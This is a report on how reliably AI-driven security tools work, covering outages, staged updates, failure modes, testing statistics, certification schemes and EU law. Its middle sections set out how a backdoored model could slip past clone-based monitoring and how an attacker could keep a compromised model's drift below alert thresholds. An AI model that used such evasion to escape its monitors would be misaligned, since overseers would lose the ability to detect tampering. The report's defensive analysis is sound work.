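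Some automatic actions are harder to undo than others. After an update on 30 April 2026, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, mistook genuine DigiCert certificates for malware. Windows uses these certificates to decide which websites and signed programs to trust. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* reports that Defender removed the certificates from affected systems. A later update restored them, but SC Media reports that some users had resorted to reinstalling their operating systems.

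A customer often cannot tell that an alarm is false. When a security tool quarantined machines managed by the IT company Mechdyne, Mechdyne's staff could not rule out that someone had tampered with the flagged file. Mechdyne's *Rapid Response to Security Incident* says they kept the machines offline until the file's maker, N-able, confirmed that it was legitimate. In such a case, the outage lasts at least until the maker answers.

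One safeguard is to limit what the tool can do without a person's approval. A company with 10,000 computers might let it isolate 50 an hour, so a false alarm would disconnect only 50 in the first hour. But if ransomware were spreading through all 10,000, the tool would still have to stop at 50 and wait. The right limit depends on how quickly someone can respond at night. A ban on deleting files that the operating system needs is easier to justify, because the tool can isolate the computer instead.

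### Releasing and withdrawing updates

Digital signatures let a computer reject forged or altered updates, but CrowdStrike's July file was genuine and would have passed that check. Staged release limits the damage from genuine but faulty updates. The vendor sends the update to a small group of computers, waits, and continues only if they stay healthy. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The vendor must also count computers that stop reporting, because a crashed computer may be unable to report the crash.

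Releasing an update in stages leaves customers in the last group without protection against a new attack while they wait. Vendors will be tempted to skip stages for urgent updates, which are also the ones they have had least time to test. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials that pressure to patch software flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

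Staged release is also much better at catching updates that disrupt computers than updates that weaken detection. CrowdStrike says its stages are meant to reveal crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false alarms. A new model that misses more attacks causes none of these, so the vendor also has to test it on known malware before release.

Rolling back to an earlier version works only if the computer can still do it. A machine that crashes on starting may never download the fix, so it needs a working copy of the previous file and a way to switch to it without help. An earlier version of a model will also be slightly out of date, which matters little for a few hours but more if the vendor needs weeks to find the fault.

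Engineers and customers also need access to their controls during an outage. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so a large outage can lock its engineers out of the tools they need to end it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes new backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using this access in April 2026. In the November outage, customers who were not already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel could not get in, because the login page relied on another product that had failed.

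### Failing open or failing closed

When a tool stops working, it can let everything through (fail open) or block everything (fail closed). The better choice depends on what the tool protects.

| Tool that has failed | If it lets everything through | If it blocks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Bot detector on a shop's website | Bots reach the site | Customers cannot buy anything |
| Login check for a payroll system | Intruders may see or change salaries | Staff cannot do the payroll |
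| Malware scanner on hospital computers | New malware can run | Staff may be unable to open programs they need |

Cloudflare now tries a third option first, which it calls "fail stale". If its software cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. If no old file is available, the bot detector fails open. Cloudflare's login service failed closed during the November outage, so users who could not log in saw an error page and none of them reached the protected application.

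An attacker with a file that crashes a scanner can get the file through if the scanner fails open, or shut down the business if it fails closed. A tool that fails open can also leave people unprotected without their knowledge. In August 2026, Windows Central's *Microsoft Defender is crashing on some PCs, but there is a fix* described a bad update that broke Defender's scans, and a computer in that state may otherwise seem normal. A rule should not require every tool to fail the same way, but it could reasonably require vendors to state how each part of a tool fails, warn the customer when it does, and let the customer choose how it fails where possible.

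### Two detectors with the same weakness

The value of buying a second detector as a precaution depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get past both. But two detectors that use the same model may miss exactly the same attacks, in which case the second catches nothing extra.

Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If *m* is the share of attacks that each detector misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

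share that both miss = *m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Attacks missed by both, out of 10,000 | Chance that the second misses an attack that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 120 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 310 | 62% |
| 1 | 500 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes joint misses almost five times as common as they would be if the two tools missed attacks independently. Tools from different vendors can have correlated misses because both vendors may call the same company's language model or train on labels from the same antivirus products. Attackers can raise the correlation further by changing their malware until it gets past both tools. A buyer cannot calculate the joint miss rate from the vendors' separate detection rates, so someone has to test both tools on the same attacks and count those that neither catches.

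A second detector also has drawbacks. If each flags 1% of harmless files and their errors are independent, together they flag almost 2%. If both run code in the kernel, either can crash the computer, so running both makes missed attacks less likely but crashes more likely. A company could put different tools on different groups of servers so that one bad update would not stop them all, but an attacker would then need to get past only the weaker tool to break into some of the servers.

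Companies may not know which suppliers they share. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that failures in the November outage were concentrated among services that used Cloudflare's bot management, and notes that such a common dependency "becomes visible only during failures". Security vendors also depend on their own central systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an automated process at SentinelOne once deleted critical network routes, which crippled the company's services worldwide. Customers with nothing else in common could have lost the same service at the same time.

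### What changed after the CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike fixed the direct cause within weeks. The sensor now checks that a value exists before reading it, and new tests put a specific match in every field. CrowdStrike also began releasing rules in stages, let customers decide when and where to install them, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. These changes make the same crash very unlikely, and releasing rules in stages should limit the damage from other crashes.

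Microsoft set out to reduce the need for security tools to run in the kernel. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a system that lets them run in user mode, as ordinary apps do. A crash in user mode is less likely to bring down Windows. The system became generally available on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the outage. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), Bitdefender and Sophos plan to offer products that use the system by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow in early 2027.

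These products may keep some code in the kernel. CrowdStrike says the new system will "augment" its kernel-level protection, which suggests that its kernel driver will stay. In 2024 the company said the driver can see activity across the whole computer, block malicious files as they are written, and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. Microsoft's system also gives competing products a common component, so a fault in it could affect several of them at once.

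Public authorities examined the companies hit by the outage as well as the technology. The US government investigated the collapse of Delta Air Lines' operations after the CrowdStrike update. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the government has ended the investigation. Separate legal duties now cover how some organisations manage their suppliers and how vendors handle product updates.

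There is little direct evidence of how well the technical changes work. Cloudflare says its new release process would have caught the November fault while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, but the prediction concerns a failure its engineers had already studied. Another outage, on 20 February 2026, began when engineers working on the resilience programme were replacing a risky manual task with an automated one and the new automation broke (Cloudflare, 2026). Vendors could provide better evidence by publishing how many faulty updates they stopped at each stage of release and how many computers each update had reached by then.

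## Can reliability be shown before deployment, or only by watching the tool run?

CrowdStrike's faulty update passed the company's checks before release, which shows that advance testing can miss faults. Monitoring a tool in use can also miss failures, because an attack the tool doesn't detect produces no alert. Buyers and regulators have to decide how much evidence to demand before deployment and how much to collect afterwards.

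### The case for control over trust

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, argue for continuing control. They consider increasing people's trust in AI, the purpose of standards that governments and standards bodies were then drafting, the wrong aim for security tools. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as delegating it while keeping some control, above all the power to stop it. By this definition, CrowdStrike's customers trusted the company before the July 2024 outage, because they could not delay its detection rules.

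The argument has four steps:

1. Trust in a tool is justified only if the user can estimate how likely the tool is to behave as expected.
2. A security tool's record is poor evidence of this. It does not predict how the tool will handle a new kind of attack, and a tool with a dormant backdoor can have a perfect record.
3. Testing cannot fill the gap, because nobody can try every input that an attacker might construct.
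4. Users should therefore keep control of the tool while it runs, and standards should require them to.

Taddeo and colleagues still want companies to use AI for security where it works well. Their goal is "reliability", which for them includes the control around the tool, whereas NIST's definition covers only how the tool performs. Part of their disagreement with the standards bodies is therefore about what the word means. NIST's 2023 risk management framework counts reliability as one part of trustworthiness and also recommends monitoring systems in use.

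The second step is a little too strong, because the monthly results of a vendor's earlier models give some idea of how quickly its next model will get worse, though they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker will find. The fourth step has a bigger problem, because whoever controls a tool has to notice when it goes wrong, and people who could not predict its mistakes may not recognise them either.

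Taddeo and colleagues propose three requirements:

1. **In-house development.** Suppliers design and train their own models, and they collect, check and store the data themselves. A breach at an outside cloud service could otherwise expose both the model and its training data.
2. **Adversarial training.** Standards set how refined the simulated attacks must be.
3. **Constant monitoring.** The supplier keeps a clone of the tool in controlled conditions, regularly attacks it to establish normal behaviour, and compares the live tool with it around the clock. A difference above a set threshold raises an alert.

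### What a clone can catch

The proposal does not specify which inputs the clone receives, and what the clone can catch depends on them. Suppose it receives a copy of every live input, but the supplier made it after an attacker had planted a backdoor in the original. Both models then have the backdoor, so a malicious file containing the trigger gets past both and the comparison shows no difference.

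If the clone instead receives only staged attacks in a laboratory, the supplier has to compare overall patterns, such as how often each copy raises an alert. A single file that the live tool misses will not visibly change these patterns, but ordinary differences between laboratory and customer traffic will.

Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker can keep the change in a compromised model's behaviour too small to notice. Checking where the training data came from is a better defence against backdoors than a clone. A supplier could also compare the live model with one trained separately on different data, but the two would often give different outputs even if neither had been compromised.

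Benign differences are also a problem for clones if the tool learns in use. A user-behaviour detector that adapts to a company's new working hours will soon classify some logins differently from a clone that hasn't been exposed to the change. If the tool makes 10 million decisions a day and learning changes one in 100,000 of them, a threshold of zero would produce 100 alerts a day about the tool itself. An agent built on a language model may also give different answers to the same question, even if neither it nor its clone has changed.

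Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge that a zero threshold can make monitoring unworkable. They argue that it might still suit systems that meet the other two requirements, because small differences should then be rare and more likely to indicate a real threat. That doesn't follow for a tool that learns in use. In-house development makes tampering harder and adversarial training makes evasion harder, but neither stops the tool from changing as it learns.

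A clone is still useful if the supplier investigates differences between its results and the live tool's. An intruder who slowly teaches a detector to accept unusual activity changes the live tool but not the clone. An analyst could review activity that the clone flags but the live tool now accepts, and decide whether the cause is a new office or an intruder. If the tool does not learn in use, a simpler check is enough. The supplier can compare a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, with that of the approved version.

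### Who could meet the requirements

The in-house requirement applies only to suppliers, not to companies that buy their tools, but many suppliers could not meet it. The maker of a language-model analyst would have to train its own language model, which very few companies can afford. Makers of ordinary malware classifiers often take their labels from other companies' antivirus products.

A supplier could meet part of the requirement by running an open-weight model on its own machines. AIDA, the team of investigating agents described earlier, worked almost as well with a small open-weight model. Running the model locally keeps customers' logs away from the model's maker and prevents the maker from changing the model without notice. But an outside company still chose the training data, so the supplier cannot rule out a backdoor.

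Taddeo and colleagues concede that their requirements may be too expensive for average commercial products. They suggest that small and medium-sized companies might adopt only some of them, depending on what they need to protect, while national security and defence systems should meet them all in full. This divides the cost reasonably but leaves most buyers without a clear standard. For example, a hospital's scanner may be an average commercial product that also protects critical infrastructure.

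The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, later took up the proposal. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), recommends the same three practices but allows "punctual checks" against a clone as an alternative to constant monitoring. Spot checks take fewer resources, but a weekly check could leave an attacker's change unnoticed for up to seven days. The report is weak evidence that other experts agree, because Taddeo sat on the project's advisory board and wrote the section on reliability.

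Pupillo and colleagues also encourage companies to share cybersecurity data for training models. This is hard to reconcile with the in-house requirement, under which each supplier collects its own data. Shared data covers more kinds of attack, which should help a model detect them, but it also lets more people influence what the model learns. A supplier that follows both recommendations would at least need to record who contributed each file and label.

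They add that people can control a tool only if they keep the skills to do its work, so security staff should keep looking for threats themselves, much as pilots keep landing aircraft by hand. They also mention that the US Navy has resumed teaching sailors to navigate by the stars, in case an attack disables electronic navigation.

### How much a clean test proves

Testing can establish some things before deployment. Suppose a tester runs *n* harmless files through a scanner and gets no false alarms. If the scanner's true false alarm rate is *f*, and the files are independent of one another, the chance of this result is:

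(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so the highest rate that the tester cannot rule out is:

*f* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test on 3,000 harmless files with no false alarms shows that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%. In the earlier example, half the alerts were true when the rate was 1 in 100,000. To show that the rate is below that level, the tester needs about 300,000 harmless files. The 259,230 Android apps in Kan and colleagues' collection would be too few even if all of them were harmless.

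The test needs more files if it allows some false alarms:

| False alarms allowed | Harmless files needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 |
| 5 | about 1,051,000 |

The tester must choose the row before starting. A vendor who could keep adding files until the numbers looked good, or repeat the test and publish only the best result, would pass too often. A scanner with a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 300,000-file test once, but a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 separate attempts.

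Good scanners can also fail this test. A scanner has a 90% chance of raising no false alarms on 300,000 files only if its true false-alarm rate is about 1 in 2.8 million or lower. A regulator who wanted to pass most scanners with rates well below 1 in 100,000 would have to allow a few false alarms and use a larger test.

Independent test files are harder to find than test files in general. Programs from one software company share code, so a detector that accepts one of them will probably accept the others. If 300,000 files came from 3,000 software packages and the detector always treated a package's files alike, the test would contain only 3,000 independent samples, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The result also applies only to the kind of software that the tester sampled. A clean test in June 2026 could not have covered the macOS files that SentinelOne's products flagged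 in July.

### Attacks that nobody has invented

The rule of three also applies to missed attacks. If a scanner catches all of 300 malicious files chosen at random from this month's malware, its miss rate for all of that malware is probably below 1%. The calculation holds only for the group that was randomly sampled, so it can't limit the miss rate for next year's attacks, which do not exist yet.

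Even a perfect sample of existing attacks would not show that a tool will be reliable once deployed, because attackers do not choose their attacks at random. Suppose a malicious program has a million possible versions and a scanner catches all but one. A test on a small random sample would almost certainly find no misses. But an attacker who found the remaining version could send it to every customer, and the scanner would miss it every time. Publishing the test results may help attackers find that version by showing which methods no longer work.

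Mathematical guarantees such as Huang and colleagues' do not rely on sampling, but an attacker can invent a change that the guarantees do not cover. The best forecast available before deployment is how well the vendor's earlier models handled attacks that appeared later, though this assumes that future attackers will be about as inventive as past ones.

Watching the tool run reveals its false alarms on the customer's own software and traffic. To learn about misses, someone has to stage attacks and count how many the tool catches. If a company staged ten new harmless imitation attacks a day for 30 days and the tool caught all 300, the company could conclude that the tool misses less than about 1% of attacks like those. If it repeated the same ten every day, it would learn little after the first day.

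### What existing checks measure

Several kinds of outside check are already in use, and only some of them measure detection.

| Check | What the assessor examines | Does it measure detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent product test | How a product responds to selected attacks and harmless activity | Yes, for the selected attacks |
| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | What a product reports or blocks while testers imitate known attackers | Yes, for a few attackers a year |
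| Common Criteria and EUCC certification | Whether a fixed version has the security functions its maker claims and resists attack | Usually not |
| Red-team exercise | Whether an organisation notices and stops hired attackers | Yes, for the tool and staff together |
| Assurance case | Whether evidence supports a stated claim | Only if the claim is about detection |

### Independent product tests

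Laboratories have long compared antivirus products by attacking computers that run them. AV-Comparatives runs separate tests for blocking and detecting attacks. Its *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* (2026) covers detection by endpoint products, including what they let an analyst see. Its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) adds that the test covers each stage of an attack and whether the product links its alerts into a clear incident. Nine products earned certificates. In the separate test of prevention and response, 11 of 14 products passed, according to its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

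A rule that refers to "detection" should specify whether a product must notice an attack, explain it or stop it. A product can block an attack without explaining it, or describe one perfectly without stopping it. SE Labs, a British laboratory, tries to test for these outcomes separately in a new programme called PIVOT. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SE Labs staff imitate the attacks of known criminal and state groups from start to finish. They record whether the product noticed the attack, stopped it before serious harm, or noticed it but let the attacker move further into the network. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027, after analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence.

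The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit whose members include vendors and laboratories, sets rules for how testers and vendors should deal with each other. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires testers to send vendors a test plan between two months and five business days before the test begins. It also promotes disclosure of where the samples came from and who had access to them beforehand. The standard has since changed, and a test plan from the laboratory Venak Security (2026) follows version 1.3.

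Compliance with the standard is evidence of a fair process. The 2019 text states that it does not "assure the accuracy of test results", and AMTSO does not endorse the tests whose compliance it confirms. Of the 15 people in the working group that wrote the standard, ten came from security vendors and two from testing laboratories. Vendor involvement probably makes the rules more practical, but a regulator should not treat compliance as proof that a test was hard enough.

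The standard uses the term "golden sample" for a version of a product that a vendor prepares to do well in a test and does not give to ordinary customers. A tester can reduce the risk of receiving one by buying the product as a customer would. This is less effective when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because a vendor who recognised the tester's account could give it special treatment without changing the installed software.

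Tests of AI agents are at an earlier stage. AMTSO adopted guidelines for testing agentic security products on 2 September 2026 (AMTSO, *Documents*) and says it looks forward to laboratories using them (AMTSO, 2026). An agent can reach different verdicts on the same alert, so testers will have to run each case several times and report how much the results vary.

### The MITRE evaluations

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. MITRE's annual evaluations test products against the methods of particular attacker groups. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti explains how the staff build them. One team studies public reports and malware samples to reconstruct how a group works and what it wants. Another writes the tools and carries out the whole attack on a simulated company network. A third checks what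 a good product should detect and how to limit false alarms.

MITRE (2025) describes a round of product tests that imitated attacks by Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks staff into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. It was the first round to include attacks on cloud systems. MITRE publishes the results but does not rank the products.

The evaluations also record false alarms. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* quotes MITRE's William Booth as saying that some vendors in the 2024 round had higher false alarm rates than detection rates. If the two rates were measured in comparable ways, those products were more likely to flag harmless activity than malicious activity, so an alert from one of them would have been evidence against an attack.

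Such a result is useful to buyers, but vendors choose whether to take part. Techzine counts 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced they would skip the 2025 round. Microsoft said it wanted to put its resources into its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave similar explanations.

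Others gave further reasons for the withdrawals. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, agreed that taking part requires a lot of staff time. He added that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year, and that it had stopped running a forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. A product manager at another vendor pointed to the test's counting of alerts, which began in 2024, and its new cloud attacks. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which competes with all three companies, called the evaluations "vendor theater" that won publicity without improving security.

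The vendors' explanation is plausible, and Palo Alto Networks has since joined PIVOT, so it has not given up on independent tests. But the company also had little to gain from a harder MITRE test, because it was already advertising 100% detection of attack techniques in the previous two rounds. SecurityWeek quotes a warning that vendors who claim 100% may be showing only favourable results or using settings unrealistic for a real company.

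A regulator could not rely on a test that vendors can leave when they expect to do badly. AMTSO's standard avoids this by letting testers include a product whose vendor has chosen not to take part. MITRE's results also cannot show whether a product is getting better or worse, because the attackers change each year. Clancy cautions against using the results as a benchmark over time. A regulator interested in drift would need to keep part of the test the same each year and add new attacks, while accepting that vendors would learn the fixed part.

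### Common Criteria and EUCC

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying product security. A vendor writes a "security target", which lists the product's security functions, the threats they address and the conditions in which the product will run. An accredited laboratory then checks the design documents, tests the functions and looks for ways to attack the product. The "evaluation assurance level", from 1 to 7, indicates how thorough the examination was. A product at level 4 is not necessarily harder to attack than one at level 2, because the vendors may have made different claims in their security targets.

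EUCC, the European scheme based on Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025. It is voluntary, and certificates normally last at most five years. Its two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", differ in the skill and resources of the attackers that the product must resist. Certificate holders must keep watching for vulnerabilities, and the scheme has procedures for patches and for reassessing changed products.

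This kind of certification is well suited to checking whether a product is built securely, such as whether a scanner rejects forged updates or lets an ordinary user switch it off. It need not cover how many attacks the scanner catches. For example, a security target might specify only that the product scans every new file and quarantines any that its model scores above a threshold. Cylance's product could have met that description throughout the 2019 bypass.

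A vendor could include a detection rate in its security target, but if it retrained the model every month, a five-year certificate would have to cover about 60 versions. Taddeo and colleagues examined the certification goals in the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, the law behind EUCC, and found goals on vulnerabilities and access to data but none that mentioned AI.

### Red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, an organisation hires people to attack it as a real intruder would. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, one team first studies who is likely to attack the institution and how. A second team then attacks its live systems, and only a small group inside the institution knows about the exercise. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the exercise together.

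An exercise tests the tool with the customer's settings, data and staff, so it can find problems that product tests miss, such as an analyst's over-broad exclusion or an alert that nobody reads at night. Testing these together also makes the result hard to attribute. If the organisation stops the attackers, the cause may be an observant employee rather than the tool, so the defenders' records have to show who or what noticed each step.

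The small number of attacks also limits what a red-team exercise can show. If the red team tries ten independent techniques and the tool detects all ten, the exact version of the calculation above shows only that its miss rate for such techniques is probably below 26%. A single failure is much more informative, because it proves that a way in exists and often shows how to close it. Red-team exercises are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for certifying that a tool has few of them.

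### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system has a stated property, with the evidence for each step. Engineers use them for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft. A case for a bank's malware scanner might claim that, over the next month, it will catch at least 90% of the new malware that reaches the bank and flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless files. Four smaller claims could support this:

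- The model running at the bank is the one the vendor tested. The evidence is a valid signature and a matching hash.
- The scanner rarely flags the bank's own software. The evidence is a clean test on 300,000 independent files.
- The vendor's models usually cope with new malware. The evidence is that each of the last 12 caught at least 90% of the following month's malware.
- Attackers have no cheap way around the current model. The evidence is that skilled testers spent a month looking for one and failed.

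Setting out the argument this way shows that testing is its weakest step. The testers did not find a way in, but one may still exist, whereas the hash is almost conclusive evidence that the bank has the right model. A buyer can then pay for more testing or put a second control behind the scanner.

The method depends on the honesty and effort of the people who write the case. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. The vendor of a scanner with a good record could make the same mistake. A regulator could guard against this by having someone outside the company write down how the argument might fail and requiring the vendor to answer each point.

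An assurance case also goes out of date when the tool changes. *Software-Defined Defence* (2026) discusses this problem for military software, which may need updates within days although certification can take much longer. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues propose incremental certification, in which assessors re-examine only the arguments that depend on the changed part of the system. Their institute, fortiss in Munich, has a program called the Evidential Tool Bus that produces a new, dated assurance record after each patch. They rate the approach as tested in civilian settings but not yet proven in defence conditions with an active opponent.

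For a security tool, incremental certification would save the most work on secure construction, because evidence about signatures and access controls can remain valid after the model is retrained. The vendor would still have to repeat the tests for false alarms and evasion on every new model. Sofia and colleagues warn that an adversary can look for the conditions the tests left out.

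## What does European Union product law require of these tools?

Most of the certificates and tests described so far are voluntary for vendors, but two European Union laws are mandatory. The AI Act (European Union, 2024), a common legal framework for AI systems, requires accuracy and robustness only from "high-risk" systems, a class that excludes most security tools. The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers nearly all security software sold in the EU, but it regulates how secure the software itself is, not how many attacks it catches.

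### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The provider must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

To be robust, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether in the system itself or its surroundings. Providers may use backup systems and fail-safe plans, among other methods. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.

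For cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoning, evasion, theft of confidential information and flaws in the model.

For a malware scanner, this would come close to a duty to keep catching attacks. The provider would have to publish an accuracy figure, defend the model against evasion and deal with drift. Article 72 would also require it to collect data on the scanner's performance after sale. But the Act sets no number for "appropriate" and lets the provider choose the metric, so it could declare overall accuracy, which is misleading when attacks are rare.

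### Recital 55 and the high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a "safety component" of one, if the law on products such as lifts, toys, medical devices and radio equipment requires an outside assessment of that product. An AI system can also have one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An ordinary company's antivirus program does not meet either condition.

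Under Recital 55, most tools that protect infrastructure also fall outside the high-risk class. According to the Official Journal text reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, components intended for use "solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* applies this to AI that monitors an energy grid's networks for intrusions, which it classifies as not high-risk. The Commission notes that such a tool alerts security staff and operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid.

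The exclusion covers only critical infrastructure, a limit that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out in a footnote. It also appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but doesn't have the force of an article. Under the draft guidelines, a cybersecurity component of a regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people's health and safety, or property. "Failure" includes missed attacks, false alarms and drift, but purely financial loss does not count as danger.

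*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. A component now has a "safety function" only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies as a safety component, whatever its purpose. The omnibus left Article 15 unchanged and did not move recital 55's exclusion into the articles.

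### Security tools that could still be high-risk

The law applies most clearly to a detector built into a product that can injure someone. For example, a hospital's infusion pump might contain an AI detector that blocks suspicious commands. A missed attack could change a patient's dose, and a false alarm could block a nurse's genuine instruction. If medical-device law requires an outside assessment of the pump, the detector is probably a high-risk safety component subject to Article 15.

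The omnibus removed industrial machines from the direct scope of Article 15 and required the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Connected devices with radios are now less likely to count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity components in such devices as high-risk. Under the omnibus, a product doesn't count as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety. A home router assessed only for privacy and fraud risks would probably not count.

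Tools with more than one purpose are harder to classify because recital 55 covers only components used "solely" for cybersecurity. A grid operator might buy one anomaly detector to find both intruders and failing equipment. The Commission's examples do not settle how to classify such a detector, since they include anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown but exclude anomaly detection that gives a human operator something to check. A tool that could automatically disconnect a grid controller would also lack the independence of the excluded example.

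A tool's classification also depends on who uses it. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, infrastructure AI is high-risk only if the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity", so the same product could be high-risk at one electricity company and not at another.

User-behaviour detectors raise a separate problem because Annex III includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and recital 55 does not cover employment. Providers of Annex III systems can sometimes avoid the high-risk class by showing that the system does only a minor task, but not if it profiles people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that evaluates recruiters and looks for departures from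 past decisions. A tool that scores each employee's likelihood of stealing data seems similar. Its provider could argue that it looks for compromised accounts and does not evaluate workers. That argument is more convincing if the tool scores accounts and sessions than if it ranks staff.

The European Commission took comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 23 July 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

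### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products, including the remote processing they need to function. A security tool offered only as a cloud service may fall outside the Act, though NIS2, a law on organisations' cybersecurity, covers many providers of such services.

The Act lists some products as "important" according to their core function and divides them into two classes. All must meet the same security requirements, but a product's class determines who checks its compliance.

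| Product | Class | Does the maker need an outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software | Important, class I | Not if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards |
| Security information and event management (SIEM) system | Important, class I | Not if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards |
| Firewall | Important, class II | Yes |
| Intrusion detection or prevention system | Important, class II | Yes |

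Under the Act's recitals, a product does not fall into class II merely because it contains a firewall or an intrusion detector (European Union, 2024). The core function of an endpoint tool that both quarantines malware and looks for intruders could therefore be disputed. If that function is antivirus, the maker may be able to carry out its own assessment of the product.

A later regulation from the European Union (2025) describes a SIEM system as a product that collects data from several sources, correlates them and presents "actionable information" for security purposes. The description does not require this information to be correct. An AI alert sorter or a language-model analyst could fit the description if its maker sells it as software.

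### Security requirements and reporting

Part I of the Act's first annex covers the product, and Part II covers how the maker handles vulnerabilities (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*).

Under Part I, a product must have a level of cybersecurity appropriate to its risks. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the opening items, which prohibit selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities and require a secure default configuration. Other items require the maker, where applicable, to control access, protect data and programs against unauthorised changes, and keep essential functions available after an incident. Users must also be able to postpone automatic security updates temporarily. CrowdStrike's customers could not do this for updates to its detection rules in July 2024.

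These requirements suit integrity and much of resilience, but they apply less directly to detection. For example, an assessor could check whether an intrusion detector keeps running when an attacker floods it with traffic, without checking whether it recognises the attacks in that traffic.

Part II requires the maker to list the product's software components, test its security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute the fixes securely. The maker must also give researchers a way to report flaws and must publish information about the flaws it has fixed. It must normally provide this support for at least five years.

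A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents that affect the product's security, but the final report is due within a month after the 72-hour notification. Such an incident does not have to involve an attacker, so a faulty update that disables customers' computers could arguably qualify.

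### Does a blind spot count as a vulnerability?

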